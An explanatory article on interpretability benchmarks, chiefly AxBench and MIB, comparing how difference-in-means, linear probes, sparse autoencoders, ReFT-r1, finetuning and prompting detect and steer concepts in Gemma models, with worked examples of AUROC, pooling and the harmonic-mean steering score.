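# Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods: AxBench, MIB and their successors

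## What the benchmarks compare, and the methods involved

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally. There are many interpretability methods for language models. Some find where a model represents a concept, some detect whether the concept is present, and some change it. An interpretability benchmark runs several of these methods on the same models and data and scores them in the same way, usually alongside simple alternatives that don't use the model's internals.

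A simple example is the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the AI company Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, which worked the Golden Gate Bridge into most of its answers. When a user asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model reads about the bridge, and they strengthened it while the model wrote. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, distinguishes this method from two more common ways to produce the same behaviour. A system prompt, which is text that precedes every conversation, could tell the model to pretend to be a bridge. Finetuning, which is further training on example answers, could change the model's weights so that it brought up the bridge without being told to.

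The demonstration did not compare the three, and which one works best depends on the criteria. The answer should mention the bridge, but it should also respond to the question and be readable. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison over 500 concepts, and prompting ranked first.

### Hidden vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it computes a list of numbers, the hidden vector, which it updates layer by layer before it predicts the next token. In GPT-2 Small the list has 768 entries, in larger models a few thousand. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the updates are additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

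new h = old h + attention(old h) + MLP(h′)

Here the attention module brings in information from other tokens, and h′ is the hidden vector after that addition. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes it as a bottleneck because information from the input can reach the output only if it is present in the residual stream at some token in every layer. To continue "The author near the senators" with "is", a model has to carry the information that "author" is singular through every layer. This is why so many methods look for concepts in the residual stream.

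Single entries of a hidden vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Most methods therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries. If that holds, the dot product of the hidden vector with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the vector strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

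Difference-in-means (DiffMean) is the least compute-intensive way to get a direction. It averages the hidden vectors of texts with the concept, does the same for texts without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose hidden vectors had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for texts about the bridge and (1, 1) for other texts. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) once scaled to length one. A new token with the vector (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5. Its second entry doesn't affect the score, because the two averages are the same there.

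A linear probe also produces one direction, but this direction is learned by training. The probe turns the dot product into a probability that the concept is present, and an optimiser adjusts the direction until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The probe can therefore use anything that helps to separate the groups, while DiffMean uses only their two averages.

Different methods produce scores on different scales, so benchmarks often compare how the methods rank examples. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three texts about the bridge score 5, 3 and 1, and two other texts score 2 and 0, the bridge text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

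### Sparse autoencoders

DiffMean and probes need labelled texts and a concept chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs neither, is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model packs more concepts into a hidden vector than the vector has entries, so the dictionary is made larger than the vector.

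Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind the bridge demonstration, give the standard form. An encoder computes an activation fᵢ for every feature i from the hidden vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. A decoder then adds up the features' output directions dᵢ, each weighted by its activation, plus a constant vector b, to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

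‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction loss. The other term penalises activity, which drives most activations to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The objective does not measure meaning, so it is an empirical finding that the surviving features often make sense to a human reader. The fit is also incomplete. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which about 65% were inactive across a sample of ten million tokens.

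The features come without names. In automatic labelling, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Researchers can then search the descriptions for the concept they want. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) contrasts this with contrastive selection, in which researchers run examples with and without the concept through the encoder and pick the features whose average activation differs between the two groups.

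A feature's label can be misleading. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description fitted the text on which it fired, using roughly 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features. The descriptions fitted strong activations well and weak ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, partly because it is difficult to generate unbiased test texts about a concept.

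### Changing what the model writes

Steering means changing a model's output towards a chosen concept, here usually by altering hidden vectors while the model generates. Steering by addition replaces each hidden vector h with h + αw, where w is the concept's direction and α the strength. In the two-entry example, adding 4 units of (1, 0) to (2.5, 4) gives (6.5, 4). Clamping sets the concept's value instead of shifting it. Clamping the bridge direction to 10 gives (10, 4), whatever the first entry was. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering can also suppress a concept. *Qwen-Scope* reports that suppressing one Chinese-language feature removed Chinese text that kept appearing in an English answer.

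Steering with an SAE involves a further choice that affects whether comparisons are fair. One can raise a feature's activation, run the decoder and replace the original hidden vector with the whole reconstruction, but this also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this by adding only the feature's decoder direction to the hidden vector, and Wu and colleagues also steer with SAE features by addition.

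Benchmarks commonly include LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources than full finetuning. It freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, full finetuning adjusts 4 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 4 has 16,000. Finetuning a model on answers that mention the bridge makes it mention the bridge, but doesn't show where or how the model represents it.

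### Patching and circuits

To explain how a model solves a task, which steering towards a concept does not require, researchers mostly use activation patching, in which they replace part of the model's internal state during a run and observe the output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) takes the replacement values from a counterfactual input, a paired input changed in a controlled way. A much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In a counterfactual version Mary does the giving, and the right completion is "John". Researchers run the model on both sentences and copy the output of a single component from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the prediction shifts towards "John", the component carries information that matters for the choice. The advantage over adding noise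 or setting the component to zero is that the model receives only values that it would produce itself.

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by patching everything outside it. If the model still produces its original answer, the circuit accounts for the behaviour.

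Patching can also target a quantity instead of a component. People who add 17 and 25 carry a one, and a language model may do something similar. Mueller and colleagues write such a procedure down as a small causal model with a variable for the carry. The carry in 30 + 47 is zero, so inserting it into 17 + 25 makes the causal model output 32 instead of 42. They then copy the features that supposedly hold the carry from the language model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and check whether it also outputs 32.

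### Four jobs that do not imply one another

The benchmarks score methods on four tasks. AxBench covers concept detection, where a method must use the model's hidden vectors to identify which texts contain a concept, and steering, where it must make the model express a concept on demand. MIB covers circuit localisation, where a method must find the parts of the network that perform a task, and causal variable localisation, where it must find the features of a hidden vector that play the role of a given quantity.

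Being good at one of these tasks doesn't mean that a method has "found the concept" and will be good at the rest. The clearest evidence comes from linear probes. On AxBench, they reach an average AUROC of 0.940 in detection, almost the same as DiffMean's 0.942. In steering, which the benchmark scores from 0 to 2, the same probe directions get 0.098 and DiffMean gets 0.239. Both steering scores are low, but DiffMean's is more than twice as high, a gap that could not have been predicted from the detection scores.

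A plausible reason is that a classifier can use any difference between the groups, including differences that the rest of the model ignores. Arora and colleagues found evidence consistent with this. They took the hidden vector from a sentence such as "The authors near the senators" and copied its component along one direction into the hidden vector from "The author near the senators". They then measured how far the prediction moved from "is" to "are", as a log odds-ratio in which 0 means no effect. On a model with a billion parameters, DiffMean averaged 3.17. Linear discriminant analysis, which rescales the same difference of averages to separate the groups better, averaged 0.29. Some of the gap may come from the rescaling itself, because it requires an estimate of how all the vector's entries vary together, and each task had only 400 training examples.

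A strong effect on the output also doesn't show that a method has found the model's own representation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that this kind of swap produces the wanted output. It had by far the largest effect in the same experiment, 10.74 against 3.66 for the probe. But DAS is flexible enough to also make a model produce arbitrary input-output pairings that the model cannot have learned from language. When Arora and colleagues corrected for this ability, DAS's score fell to 3.34, below the probe's 4.24.

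Circuits and causal variables give different information about a model. Researchers can list the attention heads in a circuit without knowing what quantity the heads pass on, or find the direction that holds the carry in an addition problem at one layer without knowing which components computed it. Even a correct, well-tested account of a mechanism may give poor control over the model's behaviour. For example, Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when one part is disabled.

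### Benchmarks before 2025

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested new methods on data they chose themselves. Arora and colleagues criticized this in February 2024, writing that new interpretability methods had only been tested on "one-off datasets". *RAVEL* (2024), which appeared the same month, likewise argued that the field had plenty of new methods but no systematic evaluation of whether they were faithful to the model or could isolate a single concept. When researchers each pick their own task and metric, two papers can both report an improvement, and readers can't tell which method is better.

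The early benchmarks were narrow. CausalGym has 29 tasks, all on English grammar and all with a two-way choice such as singular or plural, and it tests seven methods on Pythia research models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. RAVEL covers attributes of entities, and its baselines come from five families of methods, all run on one model, Llama2-7B. InterpBench supplies networks trained to contain a known circuit, so results can be checked against a right answer. Mueller and colleagues borrow this idea for one of their test models, but class InterpBench among benchmarks tied to specific tasks and models. For steering, Wu and colleagues found that earlier evaluations either relied on a small set of tasks or made the model continue from a fixed opening, which is quite different from how people use a chatbot.

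AxBench and MIB, both from 2025, widened the range of evaluation in different ways. AxBench starts from a list of plain-language concept descriptions and has a language model write training and test data for each, so in principle it can cover any concept that can be described. MIB uses only four tasks, two of them well studied and two chosen because few people had studied them, but it fixes the counterfactual inputs in advance and keeps a private test set for evaluating methods that others submit.

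## How AxBench tests whether a method can detect a concept

AxBench's detection task tests whether a method scores passages that contain a given concept higher than passages that don't. The difficulty depends on the passages, and language models write all of them.

### From a feature label to test passages

Wu and colleagues run the task at four sites, each the output of one model layer. The sites are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight models from Google. Google DeepMind has released the Gemma Scope SAEs for these models, and the SAE features have automatically written labels. For each site, Wu and colleagues use 500 of these labels as concept descriptions.

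Suppose one label is "references to bridges" (an invented example). The pipeline first assigns the concept a genre, such as ordinary text, code or mathematics, which determines the kind of instructions used. To create positive examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers instructions of that genre and works the concept into its answers. If asked to plan a weekend in San Francisco, it might include a walk across the Golden Gate Bridge. For negative examples, the Gemma model under study answers instructions unrelated to the concept.

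A detector could separate these two groups by looking for the word "bridge". AxBench therefore also has hard negatives. The pipeline lists words related to the concept, keeps the ones with several meanings, and generates passages that use them in a different sense. For bridges, this could be a passage about the card game or the bridge of a violin. Such a passage contains the word but not the concept, so a good detector gives it a low score.

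Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Generating them costs less than one cent per concept. Wu and colleagues have also released training data for 16,000 concepts.

### From token scores to one passage score

Most of the methods score every token. The example code for pyvene's *gemma-diffmean-9b-it-res*, a released dictionary of DiffMean directions, scores each token for 16,000 concepts at once. It takes the dot product of the token's hidden vector with each concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero. But AUROC compares whole passages, so the benchmark has to combine each passage's token scores into one number, a step called pooling.

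Token scores can be combined into a passage score by taking the highest (max-pooling) or the average, and the two methods can rank passages differently. For example, one ten-token passage might have a single token that scores 8 and nine that score 0, while another has ten that score 2. Max-pooling ranks the first passage higher (8 to 2), but averaging ranks the second higher (2 to 0.8). Max-pooling suits a concept that appears in a single word, such as a landmark, and averaging suits one spread over the text, such as a formal tone. Wu and colleagues describe max-pooling in their method section and averaging in their results section, so it is unclear from the paper which one produced the published scores.

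The choice of pooling strategy probably has a modest effect on the averages. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling strategies on three models, using 17 concepts and 37,693 passages of real text. The best strategy reached an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for using the last token. The method for computing the direction mattered much more, with a difference of about 0.15 between DiffMean and representation engineering, another way to derive a direction. But on concepts of medium difficulty, the best pooling strategy beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113, which is enough to reorder methods with similar scores.

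### The detection scores

These are the average AUROCs over the four sites:

| Method | What produces the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Difference between the average hidden vectors | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Direction trained to classify the examples | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 |
| Prompting | A language model's judgement of the text | 0.929 |
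| SAE-A | SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
| Bag-of-words | Word counts, without any hidden vectors | 0.914 |
| SAE | SAE feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The top three methods are within 0.004 of one another, which is less than the effect of pooling in Agarwal's experiment, so we can't conclude that DiffMean is a better detector than a probe. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce with the benchmark, has an advantage in steering, but its more complicated training doesn't improve detection.

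Prompting scores only 0.013 below DiffMean. It doesn't need the 144 training examples, because a language model can judge a passage from the concept's description alone. Hidden vectors are therefore useful for detection mainly because they take less compute. A dot product adds almost no computation if the model is already processing the text, while prompting requires another run of a language model for each passage and concept.

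### When the concept is rare

Most concepts are rare in real text, so AxBench includes a second version of the test for concepts that appear in fewer than 1% of passages. This version has 100 negative examples for every positive one.

AUROC is badly suited to this situation because its expected value doesn't change as the concept becomes rarer, provided the negatives are of the same kind. But a user looking for passages about bridges has to set a threshold and read whatever scores above it. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the positives and wrongly accepts 5% of the negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, about 95% of the accepted passages contain the concept. With 100 negatives per positive, there are five false alarms for every 0.9 correct detections, and the share falls to about 15%. So a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can be of little use for searching a large collection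 of text.

### How much word counting explains

The bag-of-words baseline uses only how often each word occurs in a passage. It scores 0.914 without using Gemma's hidden vectors, so most of the task can be solved from vocabulary. DiffMean puts 5.8% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.6% for bag-of-words, so access to the hidden vectors removes about a third of the errors.

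The hard negatives were supposed to prevent this, but they probably don't because they only control for individual words. A passage about the card game contains "bridge", but also "partner", "trick" and "trump", and a classifier that counts all the words can use these. A harder test would need pairs of passages with nearly the same vocabulary, where only one passage in each pair expresses the concept.

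The positive and negative examples may also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o-mini writes the positives and Gemma writes the ordinary negatives, so a trained detector could partly be learning to tell the two models' writing apart. AxBench's scores don't show how much this contributes, but similar problems occur in other datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

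Agarwal's best result on real text is 0.780, far below the 0.94 that the top methods reach on AxBench. The concepts and models differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a high score on generated passages doesn't reliably show how well a method would work on ordinary documents.

### What a feature's label is worth

The largest gap in the table is between two uses of the same SAEs. The plain SAE method uses the activation of the feature whose label supplied the concept as its score. It averages 0.695, even though every concept is one that an SAE feature supposedly represents, which should favour the method. SAE-A ignores the labels and picks the feature that best separates positive from negative training examples, which raises the average to 0.917.

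So the dictionary usually contains a feature that detects the concept reasonably well, but choosing a feature by its label often selects a different one. Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but searching the labels for Italy would have missed it because its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

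A label can also be correct and still lead to a poor detector, because a sparse feature may be silent on many texts that contain its concept. Suppose a feature never fires on negatives and fires on a share r of the positives. The positives on which it fires beat every negative. The others tie with the negatives at zero, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win:

AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

The plain SAE's average AUROC of 0.695 corresponds to r = 0.39, which is what features would score if they never gave a false alarm but missed about 60% of the positive passages. A mixture of good features and completely wrong ones could produce the same average. The average alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and both probably contribute.

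SAE-A needs the same 144 labelled examples as DiffMean to get its better score. A researcher who has these examples can use DiffMean instead and get a slightly better detector without training an SAE.

### SAE probes on existing datasets

AxBench allows an SAE one feature per concept and tests it on generated text. Both choices might put SAEs at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used a less restrictive test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the hidden vector of the last token at layer 20. They used an SAE to convert this vector into feature activations and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. Then they trained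 a logistic regression (a linear probe) on these features.

They compared the result with five kinds of classifier trained on the original hidden vector, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. The comparison simulates a practitioner who, for each dataset, picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. Kantamneni and colleagues did this once with only the five baselines available and once with SAE probes added, and checked whether adding the SAE probes improved test performance. They call this the "quiver of arrows". Choosing the method on validation data prevents SAE probes from winning by luck, which could easily happen if one tried SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels and reported whichever did best on the test data.

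With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly, so validation tended to overstate how well SAE probes worked on those datasets.

This was not very surprising, because an ordinary probe can find the right direction by itself when there are plenty of data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when data are poor. If features already correspond to concepts, a classifier should need fewer examples to find the relevant one and should be less likely to fit noise. They tested this in four ways:

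- They reduced the training set, down to two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and on changed test texts they often did worse than ordinary probes. A feature for the phrase "living room" shows why. It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Its label mentioned living rooms but did not indicate that the feature was specific to English.

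### Stronger baselines and smaller wins

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE features as classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why their own results differed. The Anthropic researchers used only one dataset, which may have been one of the few where SAEs win. They also took each feature's highest activation across all tokens in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token.

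When they pooled the SAE features in the same way and kept a last-token baseline, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But now only the SAE could use the whole text. To make the comparison fair, they trained a baseline that also pools. Its score for a text is

Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with a = softmax(x₁ · q, …, xₙ · q)

where xₜ is the hidden vector of token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, the softmax makes the weights add up to one, and v measures the concept. Against this baseline, and with both sides free to choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from a weak baseline.

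In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, the researchers describe this as a pattern. They write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but that these results disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative.

The best evidence in favour of SAEs comes from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the dataset's label on 25%. On these disputed sentences, the single feature matched the majority more often than a 128-feature SAE probe did, and the ordinary probe matched it least often, plausibly because a classifier with one feature has little capacity to learn the dataset's mistakes.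 However, the classifiers were about equally accurate over all 1,000 sentences, and the ordinary probe could also be used to find the wrong labels.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in user prompts when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". The two negative results aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but Wu and colleagues, a separate group, also found that simple linear methods did better than SAEs.

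### Whether better SAEs would close the gap

Newer SAE designs have not clearly improved probing, which weakens the possible objection that the SAEs of 2024 were immature. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. The newer designs reconstructed hidden vectors better at the same sparsity, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a later change to the training objective and reports almost no difference from a standard SAE on 113 labelled tasks, with probes that used one, two or five features. The test compared a single pair of SAEs on a model with 160 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

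Another reply is that human categories may not be the concepts a model actually uses. An SAE could find the model's real features and still do badly on questions about front-page headlines. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and suggested tests on models whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) runs a similar test on artificial hidden vectors built from known features. The best SAE design identified when a true feature was active with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are correct and the share of true cases that are detected. Linear probes trained on the same vectors reached 0.974, averaged over the 4,096 most frequent features.

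The SAE loses here because it imperfectly recovers the features that generated the data. A mismatch between human and model concepts can't be the reason, because the methods are tested on exactly those features. But the comparison still favours the probes, which learn from a very large number of correctly labelled examples. Nobody has such labels for the features of a real language model. The experiment also illustrates the limits of AUROC for rare concepts. The probes' average AUROC of 0.9999 looks perfect, but their F1 shows that they still made errors.

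Ordinary probes do well in these tests but can still be unreliable in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes as a safeguard against misuse of Google's models and found that existing designs generalise poorly from short inputs to long ones. AxBench can't reveal this weakness, because it draws a concept's training and test passages from the same pipeline.

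## How AxBench tests steering, and why prompting comes first

AxBench's steering task uses the same concepts as its detection task, but a method has to make Gemma express a concept while responding to an unrelated request. If the concept is bridges and the request is for a soup recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that mentions bridges naturally.

### Generating and rating the answers

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of chatbot requests, and the steered model answers each in up to 128 tokens. Methods that add a direction to the hidden vectors also need a steering factor. Wu and colleagues try 14 values, choose the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five. Choosing and testing the factor on the same instructions would inflate the scores, because the top score among 14 factors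 is partly due to luck. With 500 concepts, each site has 2,500 test answers. That is enough for fairly stable averages, but five answers per concept are too few to show much about how well a method steers towards any one concept.

GPT-4o-mini, the LLM judge, gives every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept rating measures how clearly and naturally the answer expresses the concept.
- The instruction rating measures how closely the answer relates to the instruction.
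- The fluency rating measures how well written the answer is.

Each rating has its own prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which copies this set-up for a study with human raters, describes their contents. The fluency prompt shows only the answer, the instruction prompt adds the instruction, and the concept prompt adds the concept. A digression about bridges therefore shouldn't lower the fluency rating just because it is off topic.

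The instruction rating measures whether an answer is related to the instruction, not whether it is correct. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three ratings and gives the top score of 2 when the answer is "clearly and directly related to the instruction", so a soup recipe with the wrong cooking time can still get a 2.

### How three ratings become one score

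The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with SAE features and, in *Steering LLMs?*, print some of its answers with their ratings. When steered with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. When steered with a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1, and the overall score was 0.

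AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings before averaging over answers, and this order affects the score. Suppose half of a method's answers express the concept but ignore the question, rated (2, 0, 2), and the other half respond to the question but lack the concept, rated (0, 2, 2). Every answer scores 0, so the method scores 0. Averaging the ratings first would give (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though no answer both expressed the concept and responded to the question.

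The formula weights the three ratings equally. A good answer that barely mentions the concept, rated (1, 2, 2), scores 1.5, the same as an answer that expresses the concept fully but in awkward English, rated (2, 2, 1). Users may care much more about one of these failures than the other.

An answer without a zero has an overall score between 1, when all three ratings are 1, and 2. A method's average score therefore limits how many of its answers can have avoided a zero. If the average is 0.2, between 10% and 20% of them did.

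### How prompting and ReFT-r1 steer

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a steering prompt for each concept. It receives the concept's description and a request for a prompt that will make another model refer to the concept, even where the reference seems out of place. It may add examples of the wanted behaviour. For baseball, for instance, the prompt would tell Gemma to work baseball into all its responses. The prompt goes before the Alpaca-Eval instruction, and Gemma answers without any edits to its hidden vectors. This method has no steering factor to tune.

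DiffMean, linear probes, SAE features and ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) all steer by adding αw, a direction w scaled by α, to the hidden vectors, but they find w in different ways. DiffMean and linear probes compute it from hidden vectors alone, without checking the model's output when w is added. ReFT-r1's training takes the model's output into account.

ReFT-r1 first computes a detection score for each token i:

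aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

During training, ReFT-r1 then adds the direction to the hidden vectors, with a strength equal to the average of the k highest token scores:

hᵢ → hᵢ + (1/k) · (sum of the k highest scores) · w

If the scores in a short text are 6, 4, 1 and 0, and k is 2, it adds 5w to each hidden vector. Training chooses the w that minimises

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ · (sum of all scores outside the top k)

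The first term uses the probability that the steered model assigns to each token yₜ of a training answer, given the instruction x and the answer so far. This term is low if adding w makes the training answers likely. The second term pushes the scores of all other tokens towards zero, so that only a few tokens register as containing the concept. In the example, the second term equals λ times 1. The same direction therefore has to pick out the right tokens and have the right effect on the output. When ReFT-r1 is used for steering after training, the steering factor sets the strength, as it does for the other directions, and the strength no longer depends on the token scores.

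Besides LoRA, the benchmark includes two finetuning methods. SFT (supervised finetuning) updates the model's weights using the training answers, and LoReFT learns low-rank edits to the hidden vectors.

### The steering scores

The table shows the average overall scores out of 2. The last column follows from the rule that an answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2.

| Method | Average overall score | Answers without a zero |
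|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| SFT (20 concepts, 2B model only) | 0.676 | 34–68% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 8–16% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 5–10% |

Prompting scores highest by a clear margin, but it gets less than half of the maximum score. DiffMean fails on at least 76% of the answers and the plain SAE on at least 83%, even with the best of 14 steering factors. ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as DiffMean with the same kind of intervention, so the limits of adding one vector can't fully explain the low scores of the other directions. ReFT-r1 plausibly does better because its training takes the output into account.

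Wu and colleagues also report win rates, the share of concepts on which each method beats the plain SAE, because averages can hide how consistent an advantage is. In their table, ReFT-r1 wins on 81.8% of concepts and DiffMean on 58.7%, though the paper's text gives 88.0% and 61.6%. DiffMean's average is about 45% higher than the SAE's, but the SAE feature did at least as well on roughly two in five concepts.

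Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* also ranks steering methods. It labels their scores as win rates, but they are overall scores, and some exceed 1. It lists a later method, HyperSteer, above prompting with an average of 0.917, but that average covers only two of the four sites. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead there is 0.014.

### What happens when steering gets stronger

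For methods with a steering factor, Wu and colleagues vary the factor and plot the concept rating against the instruction rating. Stronger steering raises the concept rating and lowers the instruction rating. Yang and colleagues tested more methods and a wider set of side effects, and also found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

In an invented example, the model answers normally at a low factor but leaves out the concept, so it gets ratings of (0, 2, 2) and an overall score of 0. At a moderate factor, it mentions the concept in passing and gets (1, 2, 2), a score of 1.5. At a higher factor, the concept dominates an awkward answer, which gets (2, 1, 1), a score of 1.2. At the highest factor, the model repeats words related to the concept and gets (2, 0, 0), a score of 0. The selection procedure would choose the moderate factor. Because both extremes score 0, you can't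 tell from a low average whether a method steered too weakly or damaged the text.

Steering by addition has this trade-off because it adds the same vector regardless of the instruction and what the model has already written. At a large factor, this vector outweighs the rest of the hidden vector, including the information about the question. With a steering prompt, the model can mention bridges once, where they fit in a soup recipe, and then return to the recipe.

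### Why good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe is almost the best detector on AxBench and the worst steering method in the table. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the hidden vectors of the positive examples vary most, without using negative examples. On Stanford NLP's leaderboard, its average detection AUROC is 0.652, far below the probe's 0.940, but it scores 0.105 in steering, slightly more than the probe's 0.098.

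SAE-A is also much better at detection than the plain SAE, but its steering score is slightly lower. So on AxBench, selecting a feature by how well it detects the concept didn't improve steering. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that features selected by how well they matched labelled texts steered better than random ones.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. Suppose the first entry of a hidden vector contains the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and the second entry contains only the unrelated quantity. Subtracting the second entry from the first leaves the concept, so a good classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But the concept lies along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) strengthens the concept and also lowers the unrelated quantity, which may disturb whatever the model uses that quantity for. DiffMean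 would find (1, 0) here if the unrelated quantity had the same average in both groups of texts.

Jørgensen and Hansen apply this reasoning, from brain imaging research, to SAEs. An SAE's encoder is built to detect features and may pick up on more than the feature itself, so they treat the decoder directions as the features' representations. AxBench also steers with decoder directions. The distinction between detecting a feature and representing it may explain why DiffMean does better than the probe, but DiffMean's score is also low, so other problems remain.

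### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" because the model was trained to follow instructions. The Gemma models in AxBench were trained this way (instruction-tuned), so a request to mention bridges is ordinary for them, but their training never included a vector added in the middle of the network.

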